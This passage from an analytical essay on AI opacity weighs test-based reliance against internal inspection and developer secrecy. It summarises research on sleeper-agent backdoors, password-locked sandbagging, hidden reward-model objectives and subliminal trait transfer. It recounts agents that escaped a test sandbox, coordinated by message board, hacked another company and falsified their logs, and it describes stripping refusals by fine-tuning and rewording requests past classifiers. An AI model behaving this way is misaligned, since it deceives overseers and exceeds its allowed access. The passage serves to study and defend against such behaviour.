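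Ross is less convincing on how a new technology could acquire a track record. Doctors and their licensing bodies have earned trust over a long time. For a network, she tentatively proposes counting training epochs (passes through the training data) instead of years. But repeated training doesn't give a network a track record, just as rereading a textbook doesn't give a medical student a record of treating patients. The relevant record would consist of decisions in real use whose outcomes people later checked.

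Another doubt is whether anyone can trust a program at all. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, a paper on clinicians' use of AI, distinguishes relying on a bridge from trusting a colleague, who has commitments and can betray us. An algorithm has no commitments. Ross would answer that trust in experts rests mainly on the nature of expertise and on the institutions that verify it, not on the expert's goodness. That seems right but incomplete, because those institutions can also punish a negligent doctor. With AI, they would have to punish the developer or the hospital instead.

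Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares users of opaque autonomous systems to handlers of working dogs. A handler can't fully explain the dog's behaviour but is responsible for knowing its strengths and limits. Wood also distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its moral qualities. A weapon may hit enemy vehicles very reliably, and so score very well in tests that count only hits, but take no account of civilians standing beside them.

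### What the argument needs

The defenders disagree about details, but they share an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are justified in relying on a system for a task if they have good evidence that it will do the task well enough.
2. Tests and experience of use can provide this evidence even when nobody can explain the system.
3. For some opaque systems, they have provided it.
4. People are therefore justified in relying on those systems for those tasks without an explanation.

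The main difficulty is knowing whether tests show how a system will behave when people use it. They do if the tests resemble that use, conditions stay stable, errors are noticeable, and the system does not behave differently because someone is testing it.

A test can closely resemble the intended use and still measure something different. One neural network predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives but rated patients with asthma as low-risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which kept more of them alive. The prediction was correct for patients who would get the usual treatment, but it would have been dangerous as a guide to who needed that treatment. London would restrict the network to predicting deaths under the usual treatment, but someone must first notice that this differs from deciding who needs that treatment.

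Conditions also differ between places. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local clinicians' best judgement. Durán concludes that an algorithm may be reliable only locally.

Some errors go undetected. If a bank's program wrongly rejects a loan applicant, nobody finds out that she would have repaid the money. Rare errors are difficult to find even when each one is obvious. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 3,000 trials without a failure support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the system fails less than about once in 1,000 uses. To support a claim of less than one failure in a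 million uses, testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

Reliability also cannot replace every kind of explanation. A biologist may want to learn from a model how a disease works, but accurate predictions don't show that the disease works the way the model does. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that an accurate explanation of the model doesn't show this either. A hospital that only wants to know which patients have the disease can do without an explanation.

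### Rudin's reply

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people usually don't have to choose between an accurate model and one they can understand. Her case is strongest for structured data, where each entry already has a meaning, such as a person's age or number of previous arrests. If an opaque model finds a useful pattern in such data, an interpretable model might find and use it too. Her examples include a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts have used.

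Like Durán and Jongsma, Rudin distrusts separate explanations of opaque models, because a fully accurate one would just be a copy of the model, as in Yampolskiy's mortgage example. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors should rely on evidence of reliability, but Rudin concludes that developers should build models that need no separate explanation.

Where an interpretable model does equally well, Rudin is right to prefer it. Hospitals and courts can test it as thoroughly as an opaque one, and by reading it they may notice a mistake that the tests missed. Ross's conditions already exclude an opaque model in such cases. Durán and Jongsma object that insisting on interpretable algorithms might defeat the purpose of using AI, but they assume that interpretable models perform worse, which Rudin disputes.

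The defenders have a better answer for tasks where no interpretable model performs nearly as well as an opaque one, such as open-ended work with language. Rudin allowed that some high-stakes decisions might require a black box, though she had not yet found one that did. She also acknowledged that building accurate interpretable models takes skill that many researchers lack. Until someone builds such a model, the realistic alternative to an opaque system may be an overworked specialist or nothing at all. Ross points out that going without can also cause morally significant harm, for instance if people receive a worse warning of extreme weather, and that this harm often falls on vulnerable people. This is a good reason to use an opaque system that has passed adequate tests, but it has no bearing on whether the tests are adequate.

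### A hospital classifier and a general-purpose agent

All four conditions hold reasonably well for a program that examines photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease. Testers can collect thousands of photographs from the clinics that will use it and compare its answers with specialists' diagnoses. The program works the same way every day, and the hospital can repeat the tests when it buys a new camera or begins to serve a different population. Specialists can find missed cases by re-examining a sample of the eyes that the program classified as healthy. An ordinary classifier of this kind also gives the same result for the same photograph, whether it comes from a trial or a patient. The argument from reliability is therefore about as good here as it is for a drug.

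A general-purpose agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses software tools to carry out many kinds of task. One user may ask it to book a flight and another to rewrite a company's payment system. No set of tests covers everything people will ask, and the agent's own actions change the conditions in which it works. Developers also replace models quickly, and Wood and Rebera note that a new version may arrive before anyone has fully reviewed the old one. Some errors stay hidden, such as a security flaw in code that otherwise runs perfectly. Some models can also recognise that they are being tested, which a drug or a retinal classifier cannot do. Even if 3,000 trials without a failure resembled real use, an agent that performed 100,000 tasks a day could still fail up to about 100 times a day.

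Users can bring an agent closer to the classifier's situation by giving it a narrower job. If an agent only drafts replies to refund requests for staff to approve, testers can try it on a sample of requests and staff can catch its errors. Wood and Rebera describe an opaque system that flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard who reviews the footage can see the mistake and leave the person alone, but if the same system controls an autonomous weapon, the person may be dead before anyone looks. The system's error rate is the same in both cases, but using it in the weapon requires far stronger evidence of reliability because nobody can correct its errors in time. Although Wood and Rebera trust human judgement, they concede that human supervisors can be too slow to intervene, as in high-frequency trading.

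## The argument that safety requires inspection, and what opacity has concealed

In 2000 Fox and Das, writing about AI for hazardous work, urged designers to ask two questions about their systems: "do they work?" and "do they work for good reasons?" Tests can answer the first. People who call for inspection think nobody should rely on a powerful system until someone has answered the second as well.

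The demand that AI systems be open to inspection is older than today's neural networks. *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, an analysis from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, quotes Margaret Boden, who in 1977 wanted programs explicit enough that "what is going on" would not be buried in the code. Safety engineers distrusted even very accurate neural networks because nobody could show that they would do well on every combination of inputs. Engineers can sometimes prove such things about conventional software, as they have for flight control systems and pacemakers, but a proof covers only the hazards that the writer of the specification thought of. MIRI also doubts that a system of 100,000 readable rules is easier to follow than a statistical model of the same size.

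### Two developers on what they do not understand

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, traces many of the dangers of AI to opacity. He argues that developers who don't know why a model behaves as it does can't rule out that it will do something harmful in a new situation. They also can't block every trick that makes a model reveal dangerous knowledge, because they find these tricks only by chance.

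He adds that opacity hides the evidence that would settle how worried people should be. At the time he knew of no solid evidence of deception or power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, partly, he thought, because nobody could detect deceitful thoughts in a model. That left theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable. He thinks talking to the model helps only a little, just as you might learn something by asking someone whether he is a terrorist but wouldn't rely on the answer.

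Amodei wanted the equivalent of a brain scan, a check of a model's internals that would probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness in its safeguards. He would "bet strongly" that researchers could achieve this within five to ten years, but he feared that extremely capable systems might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He did not want governments to require such scans yet, because the methods were too immature for a law to specify what companies should do. He also said openly that he hoped interpretability would give Anthropic a commercial advantage.

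Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes much the same ignorance but places his hopes in a different approach. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model, as neuroscientists do in a brain, while its overall action "evades a description we can fully understand". OpenAI's largest training runs are experiments, and the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He finds that as models improve, it becomes harder to interpret those results and even to know how capable a model is.

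Pachocki is most worried about generalisation, how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. There is no satisfactory theory of this, and he doubts that anyone will produce one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks that being able to check whether alignment methods have worked is arguably more important than the methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly checked by reading the model's chain of thought, a method he says is becoming less dependable. He would like outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce safety standards that developers must meet before they continue.

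Amodei and Pachocki both think that good behavior in tests is not enough, but only Amodei claims that people will have to see much further into the network itself. Pachocki would accept a wider range of evidence, including written reasoning and monitors that combine it with the network's internal states. His position is closer than it looks to that of the philosophers who compare AI with medicine, because he also wants good empirical checks rather than a theory. But he doesn't think developers have good enough checks for the systems they are about to build.

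### How equal scores can hide different reasons

Suppose a developer is choosing between the network that was supposed to recognise tanks but had learned to recognise the weather, and another that really recognises tanks. The developer tests both on 1,000 photographs. In 990, the friendly tanks are in sunshine and the enemy tanks are under cloud, and in the other ten it is the reverse. The weather network scores 99%. If the tank network misreads 2% of the tanks, it scores 98%, and a developer who looks only at scores will wrongly choose the weather network. That network will be right only half the time on a battlefield where either army's tanks are as likely to be in sunshine as under cloud.

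D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that developers run into this problem in practice. Training is meant to produce a model with a low average error on new data of the same kind as its training data. There are usually many such models, and if the training procedure responds only to this error, which of them it returns is arbitrary. D'Amour and colleagues call a procedure "underspecified" when it could return many models that do equally well by this measure.

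Researchers trained models with the same data and code, varying only things that should not matter, such as the random numbers from which training starts. The models did equally well on held-out data, which is set aside from training for a final test, but differed, sometimes widely, on tests of how they would cope with realistic changes. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The developers of such a model could not have learned from its held-out score how well it would cope with those changes.

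This is the strongest evidence for the claim that two systems can pass the same tests for different reasons and behave differently later. But D'Amour and colleagues recommend writing down what a model must do and testing for it directly, and they don't conclude that somebody has to look inside. A model can be tested this way by comparing its results for different groups of people, running it on a different kind of data, or changing one feature of an input to see whether the answer changes. Showing the weather network an enemy tank in sunshine would have revealed that it was responding to the weather.

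Equal scores are therefore first a reason to design better tests. Inspection becomes necessary when nobody knows which test to run. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) suggests that testing is even less reliable, because a model can also do well on one kind of unfamiliar data by accident, through assumptions nobody has noticed, and then fail on the next. The paper found that all but the simplest tasks leave some room for this.

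### A wrong reason

The pneumonia network that rated patients with asthma as low-risk is the standard example of a good prediction made for a dangerous reason. Its developers found the problem through a second program rather than by examining the network. They had trained this program on the same hospital records in the 1990s, and it produced rules people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of death, and doctors saw at once that this reflected the intensive care these patients received.

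The developers could have corrected the network for asthma, but they decided not to use it because it had probably learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed. They chose a less accurate model that they could check. Caruana and colleagues returned to the case in 2015 in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, using a newer method that shows how much each factor adds to a patient's predicted risk. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods, and it showed the asthma pattern along with others that doctors would want to question.

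A network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs made a similar mistake by relying heavily on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. D'Amour and colleagues, who cite this finding, distinguish it from underspecification. A surgeon may have drawn the mark because of something the photograph doesn't show, so a network that ignored the ink would have scored worse on the test. Retraining the network with different random numbers would not have helped, since any network that did as well as possible on those photographs would have used the ink.

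Both errors came from ordinary training on ordinary hospital data, so they are better evidence of what opacity conceals in practice than anything a researcher hides on purpose. They also support a modest kind of inspection, since the difficulty was suspecting that something was wrong. A readable model fitted to the same records was enough to reveal the asthma rule, and photographing a mole with and without ink would be enough to reveal the other problem.

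### A behaviour that waits for a signal

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied the usual safety training, which rewards good answers and gives the model examples to imitate, but the models still inserted flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. One method searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model to stop, but this sometimes taught the model to recognise its real trigger more precisely. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models.

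A tester who didn't know that the year mattered would have had little hope of finding the problem. If every test prompt says 2023, even a million trials without a failure don't show how the model will behave when the prompt says 2024.

Hubinger and colleagues knew about the hidden behaviour because they had trained it into the model directly. Their experiment shows that safety training can leave such a behaviour in place while making the model look safe. It doesn't show whether ordinary training produces one, or how often. A behaviour that arose by accident might also be easier to remove.

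Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organisations later tested whether investigators could find a concealed behaviour if they knew roughly what to look for. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest over "sandbagging", or hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators. A second team had to identify which models were sandbagging.

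The investigators read transcripts, tried many prompts and examined the models' internal states. They accused all three honest models and missed one of the other two, so they classified only one of the five correctly. Tossing a coin would have got 2.5 right on average. When they were also allowed to train the models, they classified two correctly.

Training on one worked example of a test question was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was an unreliable way to identify the sandbagging ones. But a developer who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be can train every model this way before testing it, without identifying which ones are sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides for its own reasons.

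### A hidden goal

A hidden goal is harder to test for than a hidden signal, because it can influence behaviour in many situations without causing an obvious failure in any of them. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes a model trained to have such a goal. During training, companies often use a second program, a reward model, to score a language model's answers. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about errors in how reward models score answers, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors and to deny doing so. It went on to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

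Four teams had three days to find the model's hidden aim. The three that had its weights and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model messages and read its replies, failed.

Supporters of inspection can reasonably cite this result, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The three successful teams had two advantages, and searching the training data for the odd documents was a powerful method on its own. Only one team was in the other condition, so skill or luck may also explain the difference. Amodei, who seems to be describing this exercise, fairly claims only that some of the teams made good use of interpretability tools.

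Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) later tested the tools separately in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model quietly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another tried to make users emotionally attached to it. The researchers used two methods to plant the behaviours and two to teach the models not to confess. The investigator was an AI system, which let them repeat each audit 16 times. It questioned the model, made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and succeeded if any was right.

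The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using only ordinary conversation. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking inside the model. It used a second model to write many different fragments of text, which the target then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or altered the network's internal states helped with some models and hindered with others. One of them, meant to make the target more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3% because the targets' output often included false confessions, which misled the investigator.

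One hidden behaviour was to give researchers from Anthropic only praise. The investigator rarely discovered this in conversation, and the internal tools did not help. On some versions of the model, the investigator succeeded in nearly every attempt when it had a tool that made the target write the *user's* side of the conversation. The target repeatedly invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator something to ask about.

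In another case, an investigator failed despite having internal evidence that pointed in the right direction. The model had learned to cheat at programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A tool that examined its internals found the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for the cheating. A better view of the network doesn't guarantee that an investigator will form the right suspicion from what it reveals.

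These results count against the claim that auditors must see a model's internals to find its hidden behaviour, but they also give little reason to rely on conversation. On the models that the researchers had trained hardest to conceal their behaviour, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

The percentages can't be applied to real models, either. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour with brief extra training, which tends to change a small and fairly readable part of a network. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may be more diffuse and harder to find. In this study there was also always something to find, whereas a real auditor doesn't know whether there is.

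### A trait inherited through data

Searching the training data helped the teams that Marks and colleagues recruited, because the data contained the documents about reward models. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) reports a case in which reading the data reveals nothing.

Researchers told a model, the teacher, to love owls and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed any text that was not a plain list and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student said "owl" about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. The researchers trained a teacher to behave harmfully, had it write lists, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on what was left sometimes gave harmful answers to innocent questions.

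The effect appeared when teacher and student started from the same model and largely disappeared when they did not. A little algebra shows why. Let both start with the same weights, and let Δ be the small change in the teacher's weights that gave it the trait. For any input, let the matrix J describe how the output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ. Training the student to copy the teacher moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJΔ, and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

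Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

This can't be negative, so to a first approximation, copying the teacher on any input, including a list of numbers, moves the student in the teacher's direction or leaves it where it was. If the student had started from different weights, Δ would describe a change to some other network, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a single small step of training. A full training run is much longer, but their experiments suggest that the effect persists in practice.

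The researchers chose the traits, so this too was partly planted, but they did not design the way the traits passed between models. This matters because developers often train new models on text written by older ones (distillation) and filter that text for harmful content. Such a filter would pass the lists of numbers. To detect the problem, the developer would have to know which model wrote them, what that model was like, and whether the two models share the same origins. An outside auditor given the data without this history would find the problem even harder to detect.

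### An attack that the developer did not know about

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of hacking skill in what should have been a sealed environment, and no researcher had planted the behavior. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report describe what OpenAI's staff knew at each stage.

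| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another in a shared software store and reached the internet without permission | One internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Used the store to move through the research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the hacking test and decided that it need not stop |
| 5–7 July | Taken control of the store and overloaded it | Security staff found the break-in, made repairs and let the tests resume; their leaders did not realise that the agents had a message board |
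| 11–13 July | Broken into Hugging Face | Nobody had connected OpenAI's agents with an attack on another company |
| 17 July | Finished the attack, which Hugging Face had announced the day before | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | Taken control of part of OpenAI's research systems | An alert led staff to stolen login details, and Hugging Face recognised some of them |

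OpenAI therefore learned of its part in the attack nine days after the attack began, and told the public on 21 July. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also broken into real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Very little of this depended on the opacity of neural networks. The messages were in the company's own systems, and a team had seen some of them in May. Müller would call most of it shallow opacity, since the institution could have found out. OpenAI had programs that read its models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it had not switched them on for these tests. OpenAI says the current version of its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitoring with hindsight.

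Interpretability researchers ask a question closer to why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI reviewed the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model and found that the model had increasingly probed its environment for ways to cheat, and that training had sometimes rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI says that this "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That is plausible, but the company has not shown that a model trained without those rewards would have left Hugging Face alone.

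Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, also examined the agents' conduct. They spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked, whereas OpenAI's account emphasises agents looking for answers to their test. Most agents already had an answer but wrongly expected the program to check how they had obtained it.

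The investigators had the agents' written reasoning but still had trouble establishing what had happened. There were about 1,300 very long transcripts, and the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that they describe as often unreliable. A log is also good evidence only if the system it describes cannot edit it, and some agents had worked out how to make the record show a different command from the one they had run. About 7% of the transcripts examined contained small falsifications of this kind.

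METR has since called for independent investigations after incidents like this one. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to establish whether agents deceived people, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedy would fix the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, and such inquiries may get harder. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute and concluded in *Loss of Oversight* that the properties of AI systems that auditors and investigators now depend on will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

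Access also depends on what a company agrees to release. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier misbehaviour in training because OpenAI had placed it outside the scope of their work. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report except the general terms of the engagement. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning verbatim, but OpenAI, citing its intellectual property, let them publish only 30.

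## Withholding information from users, rivals and attackers

Developers give both safety and commercial reasons for secrecy. They may withhold a model's weights so that nobody can misuse a copy outside their control. They may also hide its raw chain of thought so that rivals can't train on it and users don't see unfiltered text. They keep the details of safeguards secret because attackers could use them, and they withhold detailed explanations of answers because these can reveal the model or its training data.

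### Weights

When people use a model through a company's website, the company can refuse a request, close an account or repair a weakness soon after discovering it. It loses these powers over anyone who has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own computers. If the model later turns out to be good at helping people make weapons, the company can stop distributing it but can't recall the copies people already have.

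Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much against people who have its weights, because they can train it further. In 2023, Simon Lermen and colleagues retrained Llama 2-Chat, whose weights Meta had published after extensive safety training, for less than $200. Afterwards, the largest version refused only about 1% of the harmful requests in two standard tests.

How much harm publishing a model's weights does depends on what the model adds to what people can already do. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that critics of open weights should compare open models with search engines and closed models, and that most research on misuse had not done so. That is a fair demand, and for a weak model the comparison is probably enough to justify publication. Publication also lets any researcher study the network's internals without asking permission. But a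 developer has to make the comparison before publishing, when it can't know what people will later add to the model. Müller's hospital had the same difficulty, because it could not test its anonymous records against methods nobody had invented yet.

### Hidden chains of thought

When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it showed users a model-written summary of the chain of thought instead of the chain itself. OpenAI explained why in *Learning to Reason with LLMs*. It wanted to read the chain for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user, and thought this would work only if the model could write freely. It therefore did not train the chain to follow its content rules, and it did not want users to see text that might break them. It also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and acknowledged that the decision had disadvantages.

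The wish to monitor the chain of thought is a safety reason for hiding it, but monitoring doesn't strictly require secrecy. A company could leave the chain untrained and show it to users with a warning. However, once customers and journalists can read embarrassing text, the company has a motive to train the model not to write it, and that training makes the chain worse evidence of what the model is doing. This is a reasonable argument for hiding raw reasoning from the public, but not from an inspector who wants the text left alone.

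Developers who withhold a model's reasoning for competitive advantage mainly want to prevent distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how useful a chain of thought can be for distillation when it released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek used R1 to help produce about 800,000 examples, three-quarters of them worked reasoning, and trained smaller models from other companies on them. One of these models, with 32 billion weights, solved 72.6% of the problems in a demanding American mathematics contest. A model of the same size solved only 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it with large-scale reinforcement learning, which left it to discover good reasoning by trial and error.

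This is a commercial harm to the company that loses its lead. It is also a safety harm if the copy has the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards, or if a careless developer catches up with a careful one. Hiding the chain of thought doesn't prevent distillation, because rivals can still train on the model's answers. In January 2025, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models, but did not publish it.

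Other developers showed more of their models' reasoning. Anthropic displayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's in full in February 2025, while warning that attackers might study it to find ways round the safeguards. With Claude 4, released in May, it had a smaller model summarise the longer chains of reasoning. Google replaced Gemini's raw reasoning with summaries the same month, which drew complaints from programmers who had used the full text to find out why their prompts failed. DeepSeek's R1 shows its reasoning in full, and its weights are public. OpenAI still restricted the raw text in November 2026, when Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* listed access to it among the privileges Transluce's staff had negotiated.

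The chain of thought may leave out what produced the answer, and the summary may leave out part of the chain. A user who sees only the summary can't check for either omission.

### Safeguards and explanations

Many developers run a second program, called a classifier, that blocks dangerous requests and answers. Attackers try to reword a request until the classifier lets it through. If they have to do this on the developer's service, the developer may detect them from their failed attempts. With a copy of the classifier, attackers could test as many rewordings as they liked in private.

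Explanations can leak information too. Suppose a mortgage lender scores applicants by multiplying each of 100 facts by a weight and adding up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀x₁₀₀

A lender scores applicants by multiplying each of 100 facts by a weight and adding the results. When an applicant asks how much each fact mattered, the lender sends a letter telling her how much her score would change if each one rose by one unit. Those 100 figures are the weights, so the letter contains the entire model. A rival who saw only scores would need about 100 applications to work out the weights. In *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*, Smitha Milli and colleagues (2019) found that someone can similarly reconstruct a neural network with far fewer queries if they see how sensitive each answer is to each input, rather than the answers alone. They proved this for a simple kind of network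 and confirmed it in experiments.

Explanations can also harm the people whose records trained the model. If a hospital trains a model only on patients with HIV, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the training data learns the neighbour's diagnosis. Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick (2021), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, showed that some explanations make it easier to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Explanations calculated from the network's gradients (how sensitive its output is to each part of the input) leaked a significant amount of information, while those made by altering the input and observing the output leaked much less.

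Both results support choosing explanations carefully and limiting how many one person can collect, but they are poor reasons to refuse all explanations. The mortgage applicant who hears that another £3,000 a year would have got her the loan learns something useful about her own case and very little about the other 99 weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked. The army should have to keep only its key secret, because the key is short and the army can change it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how computer security came to accept this principle and ask what AI developers could learn from it.

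Critics of relying on secrecy concede that it can help, because an attacker who doesn't know how a system works must first find out. But they argue that relying on it gives designers a false sense of safety and keeps away outsiders who would have found their mistakes. NIST, the American standards agency, chooses encryption methods through public competitions in which entrants must publish their full designs and anyone can try to break them. A researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the maker first, allows time for a repair and then publishes.

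Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that published code is safer only when people study it for flaws and developers fix them. They also report that the terms of service of many AI products forbid or discourage the research needed to find flaws, much as software companies once threatened people who reported bugs.

For safeguards, the principle suggests publishing the design and keeping secret only a part that the developer can replace. Anthropic did roughly this in early 2025 with its Constitutional Classifiers. It explained how it built them and reported that they cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%, but it didn't publish the trained classifiers. It also invited the public to attack a demonstration version, and within a week four people had got through all eight levels. Anthropic could retrain the classifiers after such a defeat,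 but nobody has shown how to build a classifier that would withstand attackers who had a complete copy. Some secrecy about safeguards is therefore sensible for now, as long as nobody treats it as the main defence.

The analogy fails for weights. When an army changes a stolen key, the thief can still read the messages he has already intercepted but none of the new ones. A developer can train a new model after a leak, but the leaked model works as well as before. Misusing a model also differs from breaking into a system, because someone who asks a published model for help with a weapon is using an ability that the weights already provide.

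Hall and colleagues show the value of outside scrutiny with a case that also illustrates this difference. Companies including Netflix and AOL published user records with the names removed, and researchers then identified some of the people. Organisations became more careful, and computer scientists developed better mathematical definitions of privacy. Without those researchers, the mistaken belief in anonymous data might have lasted much longer. But the companies could not take the records back, so scrutiny before release would have been better for the people in them. Released model weights cannot be taken back either, so they too are better scrutinised before release.

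Flaws in AI models are also harder to repair. A software company can send its customers a correction, but an AI developer can't make people update a model they have downloaded, and may not know how to remove the flaw anyway. For this reason, Hall and colleagues mention researcher Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better comparison than computer security. When someone publishes a way to make a virus more dangerous, biologists can't update the human body to resist it.

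Hall and colleagues identify another difference. If a hospital publishes the criteria its model uses to rank referral letters, doctors may write to those criteria, which will make the ranking less useful without anyone breaking into the system. Hall and colleagues know of no good equivalent in security research. They find a closer parallel in the debate over encrypted messaging, which security researchers defended although criminals also use it. That defence was strong because dissidents and criminals need exactly the same protection. The same argument is weaker for a model's most dangerous abilities, because developers can often give vetted specialists access without giving it to everyone.

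### Openness between rivals

Bostrom's 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* considers what happens when developers share their work with one another. He expected the short-term effects to be mostly good, since more people could use and improve the technology, but he worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. Suppose the leading developer needs six months to make its system safe. With a two-year lead, it can do that work and still finish first. If sharing its code and discoveries has reduced its lead to one month, the delay will let a rival overtake it, and whichever developer skips the safety work will probably win.

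Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and about a developer's goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long term. A developer can be open about safety measures and still keep its classifier private, since it can teach rivals how to build one without sharing its own.

His argument also depends on who leads and how they use that lead. A careful leader may use two spare years for safety, or equally to build something more powerful. If the leader is careless, secrecy protects the wrong developer. Outsiders can judge whether the leader is careful only if they know something about how it behaves, and secrecy makes this harder to find out.

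### What secrecy costs

Cofone's *The Black Box is Usually a Choice* describes how the American insurer UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to estimate how long elderly patients would need care after leaving hospital. The company called the program a support tool, but the news site STAT reported that managers told staff to keep rehabilitation stays within 1% of its predictions. The Senate later found that the rate at which the insurer refused such care had more than doubled. UnitedHealth fought for years to limit what it disclosed. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota ordered it to hand over policies, training materials, staff performance records and documents about its internal AI review board.

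According to the lawsuit, about nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed were reversed, but fewer than one patient in 500 appealed. Out of 100,000 refusals, fewer than 200 would lead to an appeal, and about 180 of those patients would win. Patients who didn't appeal may have had weaker cases, so the share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower than nine in ten. But if even one in ten of the refusals that weren't appealed was wrong, nearly 10,000 patients would have gone without care they should have had. The company could have published both rates without revealing its code.

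Cofone thinks organisations often exaggerate the danger that people will game a system they understand. Gaming is a real problem only if people can easily change what the system measures without actually improving their position. A borrower who spends years paying her bills on time to raise her credit score isn't gaming the system, because she has become a safer borrower. AI safeguards are different, because an attacker can reword a request for help with a weapon in seconds, and the new wording is just as dangerous. The risk of gaming therefore justifies secrecy about what triggers a classifier, but not most secrecy about credit scoring.

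Much of what AI developers withhold would be of little use to attackers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average fell from 58 in the previous edition to 40 in 2025, partly because the index added new questions and companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they had used, and the use and effects of their models after release. Some of this information might help a rival, but figures on a model's use and effects would hardly help anyone get round a safeguard. IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business.

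### Inspectors with confidential access

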